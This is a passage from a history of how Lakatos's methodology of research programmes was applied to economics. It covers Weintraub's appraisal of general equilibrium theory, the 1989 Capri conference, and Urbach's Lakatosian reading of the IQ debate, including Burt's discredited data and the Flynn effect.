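Only the third proposition survives, and Backhouse thought even that one was closer to a rule for building models than to a claim about economic life. Adding propositions would not help. Hausman pointed out that some neo-Walrasian models have altruistic agents and others have firms that do not maximise profit, and he conceded that Weintraub's list could hardly be improved if it had to be true of every such model.

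Under Weintraub's positive heuristic, economists were to build theories in which agents optimise and to predict how an equilibrium changes. Under the negative heuristic, they were to leave the hard core untested and avoid theories with irrational behaviour or in which equilibrium has no meaning. The ban on irrational behaviour excludes much of the behavioural research that Latsis had recommended to economists in 1972.

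Lakatos had remarked in a footnote that scientists develop a hard core slowly, by trial and error, but he said little about how they do so. Weintraub's most original idea was that economists had been doing this when they worked on existence proofs between the 1930s and 1954. He called the process "hardening".

The meaning of equilibrium changed in the 1930s. Early writers required supply to equal demand for every good. Air breaks this rule, because there is more of it than anyone wants even when it is free. Karl Schlesinger, a Viennese banker, and others replaced the rule with a better one, under which supply must at least match demand and any good left over has a price of zero. Abraham Wald used the new rule in the first existence proofs.

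Lakatos had described something similar in mathematics. For a cube, corners minus edges plus faces equals 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and mathematicians once believed the answer was 2 for every solid with flat faces. In *Proofs and Refutations*, which Weintraub cited, Lakatos traced how they found solids that break the formula, such as a picture frame, and revised their definitions in response.

If the proofs are work of this kind, it makes little sense to expect novel facts from them. An appraiser should ask whether they are valid and whether the assumptions have become clearer or weaker. Evidence then bears on the applied theories in the protective belt. Weintraub's 1985 article cites forecasts of the generating capacity North Carolina would need and a study of electricity prices that vary with the time of day, which suggests that he took the belt to include quite practical work.

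Not every Lakatosian accepted that greater mathematical rigour counts as theoretical progress. Mäki later suggested calling it "deductive progress" instead. The name is harmless, but using it means accepting that economists could make this sort of progress indefinitely without learning anything about an actual economy.

### The claim of empirical progress

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg suspected that economists had found Lakatos convenient. For years they had answered complaints about unrealistic assumptions with Milton Friedman's argument that only a theory's consequences matter. Rosenberg observed in *Lakatosian Consolations for Economics* (1986) that economists who wrote about method were replacing Friedman with Lakatos.

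Weintraub (1987), in *Rosenberg's "Lakatosian Consolations for Economists"*, restated the charge before answering it. On this view, economists had embraced Lakatos just as philosophers were abandoning him, because his method seemed to make untested and even untestable work scientific. Rosenberg's short reply, "Weintraub's Aims", appeared in the same issue. The charge about economists' motives does little to settle whether the method is right, since a convenient method can also be right.

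Rosenberg had a better objection, which Weintraub reported a year later. Rosenberg argued that Weintraub had reconstructed the core, but that the real issues concerned the theories in the protective belt. By Lakatos's rules, a programme with an unproductive belt is degenerating, even if its core is tidy and its proofs are good.

Weintraub (1988) argued in *The neo-Walrasian program is empirically progressive* that the hard core guides work in the protective belt and that the positive heuristic connects formal theory to empirical research. He concluded that an appraiser should look for both theoretical and empirical progress in the applied theories. According to Martini, the applied fields Weintraub had in mind included human capital, the economics of the family and international trade. Arthur Diamond addressed the same question in *The Empirical Progressiveness of the General Equilibrium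 Research Program* (1988). Hands, usually a critic, put Weintraub's paper on his short list of possible successes, along with Blaug's and Maddock's.

The three fields support Weintraub to different degrees. In human capital theory, Gary Becker reasoned in the 1960s that an employer will not pay for training that is equally useful to other employers, because the trained worker can leave for better pay. He therefore made the definite and risky prediction that workers would pay for such training by accepting low wages while they learn. But economists later found German firms paying for apprentices' general training, and American temporary-work agencies offering free computer classes.

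In the economics of the family, Becker and Gregg Lewis argued in 1973 that parents trade the number of children against what they spend on each. Demographers already knew that richer families tended to be smaller, so on a strict definition of novelty the theory earns no credit for explaining this. But the argument also implies that parents surprised by twins will spend less on each child's schooling. Mark Rosenzweig and Kenneth Wolpin found this effect in Indian data in 1980, but a large 2005 study of Norwegian families found almost none.

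Trade theory had the weakest record of the three, because Leamer's tests of the Heckscher–Ohlin theory had already given unfavourable results when Weintraub's paper appeared.

So the belt did contain novel predictions, and some had been confirmed when Weintraub was writing. Lakatos required only that some succeed, and Weintraub's claim about the belt was therefore defensible on the evidence of the 1980s.

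### What could count against the core?

Success in the protective belt supports the hard core only if it depends on the core. Becker's argument about training needs self-interested workers and employers who compete for them, but not an existence proof or an account of all markets together. An economist in the tradition of Alfred Marshall, who studied one market at a time, could have made the same prediction. Blaug approved of Marshallian economics, as Salanti noted, so he could accept Becker's results and credit them to a different programme. The Heckscher–Ohlin theory does depend on several markets balancing together, but predictions in that field failed.

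The size of the belt makes this worse. According to Hands, it covers almost all of applied microeconomics, and in a field that large some theory is always passing a test. Hands also thought Weintraub had not explained how the belt protects the core, and that it was unclear whether general equilibrium theory is the core of its own programme or part of the belt of a broader neoclassical one. The difference matters because economists may drop a theory in the belt when it stops being useful.

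Failures in the belt do not count against the core either. When trade data contradicted the Heckscher-Ohlin theory, economists could blame the assumption that all countries produce in the same way, and under the negative heuristic they were not to question the core. Lakatos allowed every programme this protection, but he expected a programme to lose eventually to a rival that predicted more. To make that comparison, an appraiser has to know which predictions would change if the core were different. Weintraub's list gives little help, because a rival who believes in agents, preferences and connected markets already accepts half of it.

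Mathematics could still count against the core, by Weintraub's own standard. Before 1954, someone might have proved that optimising agents and balanced markets are incompatible under all reasonable conditions, which would have been fatal to the core. The existence proofs ruled this out. But if they count in the programme's favour, the results of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu, which showed that the core puts very few limits on total demand, should count against it. Weintraub's positive heuristic includes making predictions about how equilibria change, and these results make such predictions hard to derive. Weintraub could answer that applied economists do get predictions by adding further assumptions, but then those assumptions supply most of the content.

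The best case for patience with the programme rests on later work, beginning with Scarf's. In 1967 he published a method for computing the prices that balance supply and demand, using the same mathematics as the existence proofs. Economists then began to build numerical models of whole economies that relied on the programme's core. Timothy Kehoe and two colleagues reported in 1995 that one such model, once they allowed for other shocks, had predicted quite well how Spanish prices and production shifted after the country joined the European Community and reformed its taxes in 1986. Ten years later Kehoe found that models of the North American Free Trade Agreement had badly underestimated the growth in trade. An appraiser in 1985, three decades after the proofs, had almost no checks of this kind.

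Salanti (1991), in *Roy Weintraub's Studies in Appraisal*, doubted that Lakatos's ideas were useful for appraising general equilibrium theory. He began with Robert Clower's remark about the "science fiction" nature of general equilibrium theories and held that, judged in Lakatos's terms, they plainly lack the extra empirical content that makes a programme progressive. Economists nonetheless treated them as fundamental, so methodologists had looked for a way to avoid this verdict. Weintraub replied in 1993 with a comment titled "But Doctor Salanti, Bumblebees Really Do Fly", after the old story that scientists had proved such flight impossible. The joke assumes that applied economics owes its successes to general equilibrium theory, which was the point in dispute. Backhouse (1993) added a comment later that year, *Lakatosian Perspectives on General Equilibrium Analysis*.

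### Why so many economists backed it

Joseph Schumpeter thought Walras's system was the only work by an economist that compared with theoretical physics. *Views change with time* (2012), a blog post, contrasts his praise with a passage in which Blaug called general equilibrium theory a "cul-de-sac" that had no empirical content and never would, and an almost total failure even as social mathematics. In 1992 Blaug complained that economists had put enormous effort into refining the theory without getting any closer to explaining how an economy works. Numerical general equilibrium models are a reason to doubt his claim that the theory would never have empirical content, though they came from a small part of the field and have a mixed record.

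Salanti pointed out in 2012 that if Blaug was right to call general equilibrium theory a degenerating programme, a follower of Lakatos must explain why the overwhelming majority of economists endorsed it for decades. Blaug's explanation was that economists envied mathematicians. But such envy is an outside pressure, and Blaug had claimed in 1976 that outside pressures had not shaped economics. General equilibrium theory would be a very large exception to that claim, so he could keep his verdict on the theory only by giving up the claim, as he later did.

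Kirtchik and Boldyrev offered a fuller explanation. They studied the careers of about 150 general equilibrium theorists in a dozen countries, and argued that the appeal of the ideas alone cannot account for how fast the theory spread or how long it lasted. During the Cold War, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to it, paid for mathematical economics, and theorists passed on their standards through teaching and shared workplaces. The small number of theorists also makes Salanti's puzzle smaller. If only a few hundred people worked on the theory itself, most economists admired the programme without joining it, and Lakatos's method is mainly about which programme to work on. Weintraub could not give this answer, because he counted the applied economists as members of the programme.

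Economists may also have had a reason that Lakatos would not have credited. Under the theory's conditions, when prices balance supply and demand, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A leading graduate textbook presents this as a formal version of Adam Smith's invisible hand, but *General Equilibrium Theory*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, objects that it is unclear whether such claims concern real markets or only those in the model. Even an economist who thinks the conditions are never met can use them as a checklist. Arrow did this in 1963, when he compared medical care with the competitive model and traced much of what is peculiar about medical care to the uncertainty that patients and doctors face. He explained facts that were already familiar, so a strict Lakatosian appraiser would give him no credit.

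Interest in pure general equilibrium theory fell after the results of 1973 and 1974. Applied work gained prestige, and many theorists moved to game theory, which studies what people do when each must anticipate the others. Blaug considered game theory even more seductive than general equilibrium theory and just as detached from the world. Those theorists had left general equilibrium theory because of a mathematical result, and in his view their new programme had produced no novel facts either.

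## The 1989 Capri conference

Fifteen years after Nafplion, the Latsis Foundation paid for a second conference, held on Capri from 15 to 18 October 1989. Participants gave 17 papers, and de Marchi and Blaug published the revised proceedings as *Appraising Economic Theories* (1991). The theories under review included game theory, job search, consumer demand, Austrian economics and the new classical macroeconomics. The publisher advertised the book as a powerful case for judging rival economic theories using an explicit philosophy of science.

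Blaug, by contrast, wrote in his Afterword that he was "taken aback" by a "generally dismissive, if not hostile reaction" to Lakatos's method (quoted in Weiss). By his count, no more than five of the 17 papers were clearly positive about its value. Mäki, who commented on one of the papers at the conference and had never been a full Lakatosian, remembered the atmosphere as "that of a happy funeral". De Marchi, who had defended the trade theorists in Lakatos's terms in 1976, had also lost confidence in the method. In his introduction to the volume, he wrote that mainstream economists like to see themselves much as Lakatos saw scientists, but that it remained an open question whether the method really applied to what they did.

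The people judging Lakatos's method had changed too. So few people had written about economic method by the early 1970s that Mäki, then a student, could read virtually everything published on it over two centuries. At a symposium in Amsterdam in December 1985, Weintraub first met Blaug, Hands, Mary Morgan and several others who were specialising in the subject, as he recalled in *JHET Interviews* (Giraud 2022). By 1989 these people had seen Lakatos's method tried on many economic theories and had other interests to turn to.

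### Do economists test their theories?

Lakatos credits a programme only when evidence confirms some of its predictions, so his method is of little use unless economists test their theories and accept the results. Jinbang Kim examined this in job search theory, which explains how long people stay unemployed. In the basic model, a worker receives wage offers from time to time and accepts the first one above a threshold. More generous unemployment benefits make waiting cheaper, so the worker raises the threshold and stays unemployed longer. According to Drakopoulos and Karayiannis, Kim concluded that Lakatos's approach had failed to solve the Duhem–Quine problem of which assumption to blame when a prediction fails.

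Job search theorists have often met this difficulty. If a worker's threshold never changes and offers arrive at a steady rate, the chance of finding a job should be the same every month. In the statistics it usually falls the longer people have been out of work. The overall rate can fall even if nobody's chances change. Suppose 100 workers have a 50% chance each month and another 100 have a 10% chance. In the first month 60 of the 200 find jobs, or 30%. That leaves 50 workers from the first group and 90 from the second, and in the next month 34 of these 140 find jobs, or 24%. An economist can therefore keep the simple theory by assuming that workers differ, while a rival can argue that long unemployment discourages people or puts employers off. Statistical methods for separating the two explanations rest on further assumptions.

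de Marchi and Blaug also printed a paper by the econometrician Christopher Gilbert with the title *Do economists test theories?*, which used studies of consumer demand and of total consumption to test theories about economic method. Demand studies are a good place to ask the question, because economists had tested the theory many times and often got the wrong answer. The theory implies that if all prices and incomes double, people will buy the same things as before. Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer found in 1980 that British figures contradicted this for several groups of goods. They kept the theory and suspected that their statistical model had left out the time people take to adjust. Kenneth Laitinen had already shown in 1978 that, with as few observations as economists usually had, the standard test would often reject the prediction even if it were true.

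Lakatos would have allowed economists to doubt the test, and after Laitinen's result they were probably right to. But the demand theorists still needed a new prediction that came true, because finding faults in the evidence against a programme does not make it progressive.

Vernon Smith, Kevin McCabe and Stephen Rassenti discussed experiments, which remove some of these difficulties. In a laboratory market, the experimenter tells each buyer what a unit is worth to them and each seller what it costs, and pays them in cash according to how well they trade. Suppose four buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers have costs of 1, 3, 5 and 7. At any price between 5 and 6, three buyers and three sellers want to trade, so the market balances. In experiments that Smith began publishing in 1962, prices moved close to the balancing price within a few rounds. This surprised many economists,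 because there were few traders and none knew the others' values or costs.

Latsis had called the theory of the firm degenerating partly because economists did not have the demand and cost curves of real firms. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the curves themselves. They still need auxiliary hypotheses, such as that participants understand the rules and care about the money. But they can check some of these by repeating the experiment with clearer instructions or higher pay, whereas economists using historical data, such as the 1947 trade figures, cannot rerun the events that produced it.

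Smith and his two co-authors nevertheless thought economics had made far less Lakatosian progress than the size and prominence of the profession warranted. They blamed incentives, arguing that economists make careers by responding to earlier papers, so theorists tend to pick problems from the literature and pay less attention to observations than physical scientists do. They thought theorists would make more useful predictions if they worked on problems from the laboratory and the outside world. They were criticizing economists more than Lakatos, since they used his idea of progress to judge the field.

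Morgan's paper compared two rival ways of doing econometrics, the statistical study of economic data. Lakatos's method requires such a comparison, but most earlier appraisals, as Mäki pointed out, had looked at one programme at a time. In process analysis, the economist treats events as a sequence. Suppose farmers harvest 5 tonnes plus half a tonne for each coin of last year's price, and this year's price is 20 coins minus one for each tonne harvested. If last year's price was 14, this year's harvest is 12 and the price is 8, and next year's harvest is 9 and the price is 11. In the simultaneous-equations approach, the economist assumes that price and harvest settle together, and solves both equations at once to get a harvest of 10 tonnes and a price of 10 coins.

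The simultaneous approach dominated econometrics after the Second World War. According to Drakopoulos and Karayiannis, Morgan found that Lakatos's method could not account for the decline of process analysis. Roger Backhouse, who commented on her paper, was persuaded that the two groups had different presuppositions and ways of attacking problems. He was tempted to describe these as two hard cores and wanted to see someone try it formally, but he warned against applying Lakatos too rigidly.

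A dispute like this is hard to settle by counting novel facts, because economists can use either technique with almost any theory. The losing side also recovered somewhat after 1980, when Christopher Sims proposed models in which every variable depends on the past values of all the others. Economists who use these models often assume that shocks pass through the economy in a fixed order. As with monopolistic competition, it would have been a mistake to dismiss the older approach early.

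Several other participants found the method unhelpful. Marina Bianchi and Hervé Moulin thought it missed the insights of game theory, and Ian Steedman thought it did little to explain how economic theories are related. Hoover and Maddock, who wrote on macroeconomics, both had trouble deciding where one programme ended and another began.

### Why should novel facts matter?

Hands asked in his paper why Lakatos had wanted novel facts. He traced the demand to Popper, who thought a new theory should rule out something the old one allowed, because otherwise scientists could rescue any theory by adding excuses. Popper also expected scientists to discard theories that failed. Lakatos gave failed predictions a much smaller role, since he thought every theory faces contrary evidence from the start. As Weiss relates, Hands argued that Lakatos had thereby left novel facts to carry "the entire burden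 of scientific progress".

Popper had hoped to show that scientists who followed his rules would get closer to the truth. This mattered particularly for economics. He held that social scientists must assume that people act appropriately in their situation, even though this assumption is false. Economists are therefore usually choosing between false theories and need to know which is nearer the truth.

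On Popper's definition, theory A is nearer the truth than theory B if A implies every true statement that B implies, B implies every false statement that A implies, and the two theories do not imply all the same statements. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý each proved that no false theory can meet this condition. Suppose that inflation is really 4% and unemployment 6%. Theory A predicts 4% and 8%, while theory B predicts 9% and 8%. A looks better because it has one figure right. But A implies that inflation is 4% and unemployment is 8%, a false statement that B does not imply, so A fails the test. The same thing happens whenever a false theory gains a truth but keeps an error, because the two joined together make a new false statement.

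Popper admitted in 1983 that his definition had failed. Philosophers have proposed others but have not agreed on one. Hands concluded that economists should not use novel facts as their only test of progress. He also complained of "novel fact hunts", in which economists argued over definitions of novelty, learned little, and neglected the more useful parts of Lakatos's scheme, such as the hard core and the heuristics.

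His argument removes one reason for valuing novel facts, but a simpler one remains. A theorist can adjust a theory until it fits facts that are already known, so the fit proves little, but cannot do this with facts that are still unknown. This reason does not depend on a definition of closeness to the truth. It is a good reason to give novel facts extra weight, but it does not justify Lakatos's stricter rule that only novel facts count in a programme's favour.

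### How many novel facts had economists found?

In his 1993 survey of Popper and Lakatos in economics, Hands also reviewed two decades of appraisals. He set many of them aside because economists had used "hard core" and especially "novel fact" so loosely that little could be learned from their studies about Lakatos's method. In the careful studies, novel facts were rare, and the few possible successes were only a very small part of what economists regard as major theoretical advances.

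Economists more often count it as progress when someone explains a well-known fact in a new way or with fewer assumptions. Hands thought they were right. He concluded that predicting novel facts may be enough for progress in special cases but is not generally necessary, and that Lakatos's method does not tell economists which theories to accept. He was still kinder to Lakatos than to Popper, whose rules, if strictly followed, would "virtually destroy" existing economic theory.

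Someone who thinks poorly of economics could conclude the opposite, that most of the supposed advances were not advances. Lakatos wrote in 1971 that philosophers should reject any definition of science that excludes the acknowledged best work. By this rule, Hands's finding counts against the method. But the rule works only where people agree on which work is best. Economists lack the broad agreement that physicists have, as the argument over general equilibrium theory showed.

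### Blaug's defence

In his Afterword, Blaug identified two main complaints from the conference, that nobody could write down exactly what the hard core of an economic programme contains and that novel facts are the wrong measure of progress in a social science. He thought neither was fatal. The remaining problem was that economists did not seem to behave as Lakatos expected, which Blaug answered by dividing Lakatos's ideas in two, in a passage that Salanti quotes.

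He had not separated these two claims in 1976, when he wrote about Keynes. He now kept MSRP, short for the methodology of scientific research programmes, as the name for the standard itself and used MHRP, the methodology of historiographical research programmes, for the claim that scientists follow it. In his view, neither claim implied the other. Economists said that theories should be tested but rarely acted on this, so he thought MHRP was largely false in economics. MSRP might still be right, because a standard can be sound even if people don't follow it.

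This is a good answer to anyone who objects only that economists ignore the standard. But Lakatos had defended his standard by arguing that it made sense of the history of science, and Blaug could no longer use that argument for economics. He could not easily use Popper's link between testing and truth either, because Hands had explained at the same conference why it had failed. In Salanti's view, Blaug could only recommend that economists try to falsify their theories and so make their subject more relevant.

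Salanti thought the division was wise for a methodologist but less convincing for a historian. If economists do not follow the standard, any progressive programme is an unintended result of their work, and the historian still has to explain it. He thought this was not very difficult for the Keynesian revolution, where he accepted Blaug's case, but that it was for general equilibrium theory. Blaug was drawn to Popper as well as to Lakatos. Jarvie (1993), reviewing the conference volume, thought Blaug's sympathies were torn, because in the 1992 edition of *The Methodology of Economics* he still defended Popper's falsificationism rather than Lakatos's method. In 1994 Blaug subtitled an essay "Confessions of an Unrepentant Popperian".

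In 1976 Blaug had expected rational reconstruction to explain virtually every success and failure in the history of economics, but in 2001 he called it a "sin" of which he had been guilty himself. By then he used the term for historians' practice of restating old ideas as modern mathematical models to interest their colleagues, whereas Lakatos had meant a history that shows which choices were reasonable. But the historical reconstructions that Blaug now preferred also exclude Lakatos's version.

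Blaug's reasons had little to do with Capri. O'Brien (2013), in *Mark Blaug*, a memoir for the British Academy, calls the approach of Blaug's 1962 textbook "absolutist", meaning that he asked whether old theories were right or wrong. Blaug later drew back because he thought people could use this approach to support claims about Adam Smith that Smith's text does not support. He considered it preposterous, for example, to say that twentieth-century general equilibrium theorists had finally proved Smith's conjecture. Salanti reports another explanation from John Davis, a historian of economics, that Blaug wanted an argument against economists who dismissed the history of their subject, and found one in the idea that present theories depend on the path by which economists arrived at them.

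### After Capri

Salanti noticed that the methodologists at Capri were mostly negative about Lakatos, while several participants who wrote detailed histories still described their subjects as research programmes. The methodologists had looked for progressive programmes and had trouble finding any. The historians mainly wanted to mark off a part of economics whose development they could follow, which required the hard core and the heuristics but not the novel facts.

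John Vint's 1994 study of the wages fund, which Drakopoulos and Karayiannis describe, is a good example of the historians' approach. Many British economists of the early nineteenth century held that employers had a fixed sum available for wages. If the sum is £1 million and there are 20,000 workers, the average wage must be £50, and a trade union that wins more for some workers leaves less for the rest. Vint identified the theory's hard core and traced its origin, success and degeneration until economists abandoned it. Unlike someone appraising a programme that is still active, he knew the outcome.

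Salanti (1994), in *On the Lakatosian apple of discord in the history and methodology*, thought that the historians' habit kept economists from seeing that a fact can be novel because it did not exist before, as well as because nobody knew about it. Option prices illustrate the point, though the example is not his. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option, a contract that gives its owner the right to buy a share later at an agreed price. Market prices at first often differed widely from the formula, but within a few years they moved much closer to it, partly because traders had begun to use it. An appraiser could count this as a confirmed prediction, or as something the traders brought about themselves. Lakatos worked mainly from physics, where theories do not change the objects they describe, and he had no rule for such cases.

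Economists outside the specialist field also kept using Lakatos's vocabulary. In 2005, when most methodologists had lost interest, Drakopoulos and Karayiannis found recent examples of Lakatos's and Kuhn's ideas in monetary, development and health economics. They suggested this was "mumpsimus", Joan Robinson's word for persisting with a theory out of habit. A simpler explanation is that "research programme" is a handy name for a group of related theories that people can use without accepting anything Lakatos said about progress.

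The methodologists moved towards studying how economists work and persuade each other. Deirdre McCloskey had begun this in 1983 by reading economics as a kind of writing. She observed that Paul Samuelson wrote "we" when he presented mathematical results, which any trained reader must accept, and "I" when he drew economic conclusions, which he had to argue for. Weintraub had changed direction well before Capri. He told Giraud that Arjo Klamer, a former student, had handed him a bag of books by philosophers and sociologists of knowledge and refused to discuss history until Weintraub had read them. He came to think that historians should explain how economic knowledge developed rather than judge it, and as an associate editor of the journal *History of Political Economy* he encouraged others to do the same.

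Some people at the Capri conference already worked this way. Harry Collins, a sociologist who had studied how physicists settle disputes over experiments, commented on Smith's paper. *History of Political Economy* published papers from the conference by Collins, by the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina and by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

*Reflection without Rules* (Hands, 2001) gave the fullest account of the change and argued for it. Hands described traditional economic methodology as taking rules from a "shelf of scientific philosophy" and applying them to economics. Philosophers of science had stopped agreeing about the rules, so economists no longer had a standard worth borrowing. Hands surveyed the alternatives, which included using psychology and evolutionary theory to study how people acquire knowledge, examining how groups of scientists come to accept a claim, and treating scientists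 as people who respond to incentives, as Smith and his co-authors had done at Capri. He did not propose to ban the older kind of work, which he had done himself. He thought Lakatos had failed to provide a way to separate good economics from bad, but might still be useful to historians with more modest aims.

Salanti's example from 2012 illustrates what the newer approach can and cannot do. Two manufacturers must each decide whether to sell directly to customers or through an independent shop. In 1988 Giacomo Bonanno and John Vickers built a model in which each does better with a shop. The manufacturer charges its shop more than the goods cost to make, so the shop sets a high retail price, and the rival's shop responds by raising its price too. Both manufacturers then collect the shops' profits through a franchise fee. But if the contracts are private, the rival's shop cannot see the wholesale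 price and has no reason to respond, so the advantage disappears. In 2012 two other economists showed that the advantage returns, even with private contracts, if each shop assumes that its rival has been offered the same terms.

A Lakatosian appraiser would find no confirmed novel fact in this sequence and would probably call it degenerating. Salanti wanted to understand why so many economists work on such models, and he thought methodologists could learn from watching them. But he also pointed out that the models do not establish which explanation is true of actual franchises. On that point he agreed with Blaug, who had complained for decades that economists were neglecting the real world.

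## The IQ debate: Urbach's appraisal of two rival programmes

Peter Urbach, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compared two rival programmes, whereas most economists who used Lakatos's method measured the progress of only one. His paper "Progress and Degeneration in the 'IQ Debate'" came out in two parts in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1974. Lakatos had encouraged him to write it (Egeland 2022, *Theories of Independent Intelligences as a Lakatosian Research Program*). Urbach judged that the hereditarian programme, whose members attribute differences in IQ mainly to genes, was progressive, and that the environmentalist programme, whose members attribute them to upbringing, schooling and culture, was degenerating.

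By then the debate had lasted five years and become bitter. In 1969 Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley, argued that genes explain most of the differences in IQ among white Americans and Europeans, and that extra schooling for poor children had generally failed to raise their scores. He added, more tentatively, that genes probably explain part of the 15-point gap between the average scores of black and white Americans. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. According to Time's *Intelligence*, lawyers resisting school integration in two Virginia counties quoted Jensen in court. In 1973 protesters attacked Hans Eysenck, Jensen's best-known British ally, as he tried to lecture at Urbach's own university.

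### Differences within a group and gaps between groups

Jensen's claims about individuals and about groups need different evidence, and the word "heritability" has led many people to confuse the two. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that comes from genetic differences. It does not measure how far genes produce the trait. *How heritability misleads about race* (Block, 1995) gives the example of finger number. People have ten fingers because of their genes, but most people with fewer lost some in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is very low.

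Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If growing up together adds equally to the similarity of both kinds of twins, doubling the difference between their correlations gives the heritability. In a 1981 review, Thomas Bouchard and Matt McGue found average IQ correlations of 0.86 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins, which gives 2 × (0.86 − 0.60) = 0.52. By that estimate, genes account for about half the variation in IQ.

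A trait can be highly heritable within groups even when the gap between them is not genetic. Suppose a gardener sows the same mixture of seeds in two beds, one with uniformly rich soil and one with uniformly poor soil. The plants grow to 90, 100 and 110 centimetres in the rich bed and to 60, 70 and 80 in the poor one. The variation within each bed is entirely genetic, so heritability there is 100%, but the 30-centimetre gap between the beds' average heights comes entirely from the soil.

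In 1996 an American Psychological Association task force put the heritability of IQ among white Americans at about 0.75 and found no support for a genetic explanation of the black–white gap. Rushton and Jensen (2005) report both findings in *Thirty Years of Research on Race Differences in Cognitive Ability*. They accept that the causes of IQ differences within groups need not explain a gap between groups, but they think those causes become plausible candidates.

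### How Urbach drew the two programmes

Urbach traced the hereditarian programme to Francis Galton (1869) and the environmentalist one to the behaviourist John B. Watson (1924). The table follows the summary of Urbach's scheme by Rushton and Jensen, who were both committed hereditarians.

| | Hereditarian | Environmentalist |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core: ability | Everyone has some level of general intelligence, which affects all mental work | People learn a number of separate mental skills |
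| Hard core: differences | Differences between individuals and between groups are largely genetic | All observed differences come from the environment |
| Positive heuristic | Improve the tests, compare relatives, look for biological correlates | Look for environmental causes and for bias in the tests |

By 1974 researchers had checked several predictions of each kind. A child gets half its genes from its father. If genes decided everything and couples paired off at random, the children of men in one occupation should on average score halfway between their fathers' average and 100. In 1961 the British psychologist Cyril Burt reported that men in the highest professions averaged 139.7 and their children 120.8, close to the halfway point of 119.9. He reported averages of 84.9 for unskilled workers and 92.6 for their children, close to the halfway point of 92.5.

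Hereditarians also predicted that the children of married cousins would score lower on IQ tests, which environmentalists had no reason to expect. These children are more likely to inherit two copies of the same rare harmful variant, which would lower their scores if such variants affect intelligence. William Schull and James Neel reported lower scores among such children in Japan in 1965, and the difference of a few points remained after they allowed for the parents' social position.

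The environmentalists' plan led them to predict that extra teaching would close the gaps. In 1969 evaluators of Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children, found that most gains had faded after two or three years of school. Daniels, in *IQ, Heritability, and Human Nature*, recalls that by 1972 *Fortune* and other magazines were announcing a crisis in environmentalist theories because the reforms of the 1960s had failed. Environmentalists could reasonably answer that a year of preschool is a small change in a childhood, but under Lakatos's rules this answer does not count as progress until it leads to a new prediction that comes true.

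Urbach's verdict is easy to understand given this record. But the results about fathers and cousins concern differences within a population, while the hereditarian hard core in the table also covers differences between groups. If an appraiser scores the core as a whole, success in explaining differences within a population raises the standing of the claim about differences between groups, for which it is not evidence.

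### Objections to the scheme

The same journal published two replies, Deakin's *On Urbach's analysis of the ‘iq debate’* (1976) and Tizard's *Progress and Degeneration in the ‘Iq Debate’* (1976). Other scientists had already doubted that either side had enough evidence to claim victory. Dixon reported in *Stock questions* (September 1974) that Barbara Tizard had shown a London symposium the defects in both camps' evidence.

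One difficulty is that the environmentalist core leaves no room for genes at all. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, calls himself an anti-hereditarian, yet thinks it naive to expect any genetic effect to be zero and can name only one current writer who does. The position had a stronger advocate in 1974, when the Princeton psychologist Leon Kamin argued that no existing data should persuade a prudent person that IQ is heritable. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, offered another alternative to Jensen's view. He accepted that genes matter a great deal within populations but argued that the gap between black and white Americans was environmental, a position that fits neither of Urbach's programmes.

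One can also accept the hereditarians' claims about ability without accepting their claims about genes. Egeland defends their view of general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor they extract from these correlations *g*. In 1967 Joy Paul Guilford proposed 150 separate abilities that should not correlate with each other. When other researchers reanalysed his data, all the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.45. Egeland therefore judges the theories of independent intelligences to be degenerating. An environmentalist can accept this result and still hold that schooling raises *g*, so the result should not count against the environmentalists' explanation of why people differ.

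### Burt's data

Burt's most famous figures concerned identical twins brought up apart, whose similarity cannot come from sharing a home. He reported the same correlation, 0.771, for 21 pairs in 1955, "over 30" pairs in 1958, and 53 pairs in 1966. A correlation hardly ever stays the same to three decimal places when a researcher adds new cases. Kamin drew attention to the repetition in the early 1970s. His article on the debate, *The science and politics of I.Q* (Kamin, 1974), appeared in the same year as Urbach's, and Tizard cited it in replying to Urbach.

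In 1976 the *Sunday Times* accused Burt, who had died five years earlier, of fraud. In 1978 the psychologist Donald Dorfman argued in *Science* that Burt had also made up the figures on fathers and children. Fletcher (1991) questioned the case against him in *Science, Ideology, and the Media*, and historians still disagree about whether he was dishonest or only careless. Either way, researchers no longer rely on his numbers.

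The loss of Burt's data hurt some of the hereditarians' predictions more than others. James Shields had found a correlation of about 0.77 in 44 pairs of separated British twins in 1962, and Bouchard and his colleagues in Minnesota reported about 0.7 in 1990, so the twin result survives without Burt. The result on fathers and children was damaged much more. Whenever two quantities correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, whatever the cause, so environmentalists could also expect the children of professionals to score closer to 100 than their fathers. The hereditarian prediction was risky because it put the children's average exactly halfway between their fathers' average and 100, and the evidence for that figure was Burt's.

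Lakatos expected appraisers to revise their verdicts as new evidence came in, but mostly because a programme had made new predictions. In Burt's case, the programme had not changed but lost one of its past successes. To find out how much of Urbach's verdict still stands, one has to check who collected the data behind each confirmed prediction. An appraiser who had listed each success with its source could have done this quickly in 1976.

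### Flynn's gains

In 1984 Flynn reported that Americans had gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. He compared the scores of people who had taken both an old and a new version of a test. They scored higher on the old version, which measured them against an earlier generation. Psychologists had overlooked the rise because they reset the average to 100 each time they revised a test. By 1987 Flynn had found gains of 5 to 25 points within a generation in 14 countries, which is much too fast for genetic change.

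Part of the cause may be that modern children have learned to classify things abstractly. Cato Unbound, an online magazine, gave the example of asking what dogs and rabbits have in common. A child today is more likely to answer that both are mammals than that people use dogs to hunt rabbits.

A trait can be highly heritable while its average rises, as in a garden where the soil improves every year. Peter Visscher, William Hill and Naomi Wray made this point in 2008, in a passage quoted in Debunking Denialism's *Debunking Race Pseudoscience* (2018). The rise in IQ scores did not refute what Urbach's hereditarians claimed about differences within a population, but it badly weakened Jensen's argument about groups.

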